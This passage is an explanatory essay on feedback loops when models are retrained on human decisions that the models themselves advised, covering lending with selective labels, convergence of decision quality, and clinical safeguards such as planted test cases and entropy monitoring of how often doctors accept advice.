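The lender approves anyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%. If the lender could see what every applicant would do, the best value of θ would be 0, which treats both kinds alike, and the lender would approve everyone. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, only B applicants get loans. They all repay, so retraining on their records raises θ to its maximum. If that maximum is 5, the model predicts a 99.3% chance of repayment for B applicants and a 0.7% chance for A applicants. Its predictions for the people who got loans are almost perfect, but the lender has turned away 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid.

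This example includes no human overrides. If some loan officers approved A applicants against the model's advice, those loans would reveal the error, which would stay hidden if officers always followed the model.

Valdrighi and colleagues address this problem by keeping the rejected applicants in the training data with a range of possible repayment rates, then choosing the model that does best in a nearly worst-case version of that range. They prove that this keeps the model within a limited distance of the one it would have reached with complete data. In lending simulations, it performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. But the method needs a trustworthy range, and the guarantee becomes much weaker if the lender can say only that between 0% and 100% of rejected applicants would have repaid.

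### Improvement and decline can look alike

Retraining on advised decisions can make a system better or worse. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) describe the result as depending on whether people improve or worsen advice of a given quality. If they improve it, the next model learns from better decisions than the last one did, and if they worsen it, the next model learns from worse ones. Either trend continues until people no longer change the quality of the advice.

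Here is an invented rule that shows the arithmetic, with quality measured from 0 to 100:

quality of people's decisions = quality of advice + (92 − quality of advice) / 2

If each new model copies those decisions exactly, a model that starts at 72 rises to 82, then 87, and approaches 92. A model that starts at 98 falls to 95, then 93.5, and also approaches 92, so learning from the same people improves the weak model but makes the strong one worse.

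The 92% figure comes from an experiment in which 1,408 people each solved ten puzzles with a model's help. The task was to choose the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, and a computer can find the correct answer. People improved on advice of many quality levels, but sometimes submitted a worse answer than the one suggested, even though they could easily have compared the two. Offering more money for better answers made no difference. Sühr and colleagues estimate that repeated retraining would settle at about 92% of the best possible value.

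Once the process settles, the model and the people agree, whether at 92 or at 50, so a company that grades its model by how well it matches people's decisions can't tell which has happened. Sühr and colleagues recommend having outside experts confirm some diagnoses, or following up on patients, and training only on decisions that are probably correct.

### Asking for a judgement before the advice

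The most common proposal is to make people commit to a view before they see the system's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion first became noticeably more likely to defer to it. But Neely reports that giving an opinion first didn't improve performance in the heart-sound trial. When the AI was always wrong, physicians who gave their opinion first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

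That result is a good reason not to rely on this safeguard to protect patients. It is a weaker reason not to record first answers, as in the log described earlier, because the tool could learn from them even if the final decisions were no better.

The extra step takes time, and doctors may put little thought into an answer they expect to revise. The hospital could ask for it in a random tenth of cases, which would reduce the burden and still show how often the advice changes doctors' minds. Even these answers won't stay fully independent of the tool, because doctors who have used it for years will have picked up some of its tendencies.

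### Bringing back suppressed advice

A system can escape the loop only by giving some of the advice it has learned to withhold. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally showing such recommendations and checking them against cases kept out of training. They also suggest comparing the system with clinical guidelines and tracking what it has stopped recommending. Their whole framework, including these ideas, is untested.

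If the invented clinic brought back the referral advice for a random 5% of the 90 patients who no longer receive it, clinicians would see only four or five such cases a month, and the clinic would need almost a year to collect 50. Clinicians who refer too little would probably reject the advice again in most of these cases, so the new data would mostly repeat their earlier opinion. The clinic would learn more from what happened to patients who were referred or, where the stakes allow it, from a random check of the kind described earlier.

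Some of the suppressed advice will have been correctly scored low, and a clinician who accepts nearly everything may follow it. The clinic could send these cases to a second reviewer first, or leave out any recommendation that could do serious harm. The clinic should start with the list of discontinued advice, which takes much less effort and puts no patient at risk.

### Planting cases with known answers

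Neely proposes slipping known errors into the work that people review and measuring how many they catch. This directly measures how well people check, which an agreement rate can't do. The hospital would have to plant correct advice too, because a doctor who rejected everything would catch every error. If a doctor rejects 12 of 20 wrong recommendations and 4 of 20 correct ones, the doctor is three times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a correct one, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. But with only 20 errors, the doctor's true rate of catching them could be from about 40% to 80%, so the test would give a more precise estimate for a whole department than for one doctor.

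A hospital can't test doctors by giving them false advice about real patients, so it would need to use past or simulated cases. Doctors may recognise these cases and take more care than usual. The hospital also needs cases where it knows the correct answer, and those may be easier than the cases that cause problems on the ward.

Planted errors may change doctors' behaviour as well as measure it. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who had seen an automated aid make mistakes checked its advice more. It also argues that people may learn less about judging for themselves from an assistant that is always right. But Dietvorst and colleagues' participants abandoned a good model after seeing it make mistakes. The hospital should therefore tell doctors afterwards which errors it planted and how often the tool makes mistakes in normal use.

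### Watching how people accept

Singh and colleagues give the example of a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without judging them. They suggest monitoring the *entropy* of each person's acceptances, a measure of how unpredictable they are:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of recommendations that the person accepts. H is 0 for someone who always accepts, 0.29 for someone who accepts 95%, and 0.72 for the doctors in the invented hospital, who accept 80%. H is highest, at 1, for someone who decides by tossing a coin, so a high value doesn't indicate good judgement. A low value may be harmless, since a careful doctor with an excellent tool would accept nearly all its advice.

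Entropy is useful mainly for deciding which doctors to check. The hospital could give more planted cases to doctors with very low entropy, and give their acceptances little weight in training until the results are in. The reduced weight would slow the tool's learning, particularly when it is new and most needs data. If doctors discover that the hospital is watching their acceptance rates, some will reject a few recommendations at random to look attentive, and the tool will learn from those rejections too.

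Sudden changes across a whole department, like the jump in overrides in the heart-sound trial, are harder to fake and easier to interpret than a slow drift towards acceptance. With a slow drift, the tool may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking. The invented hospital could find out which by following the patients it sends home. When its doctors stopped looking at half of their cases, the rate of serious events among patients sent home rose from 3% to 3.6%, but with only 1,000 patients a rise that small could easily be chance.
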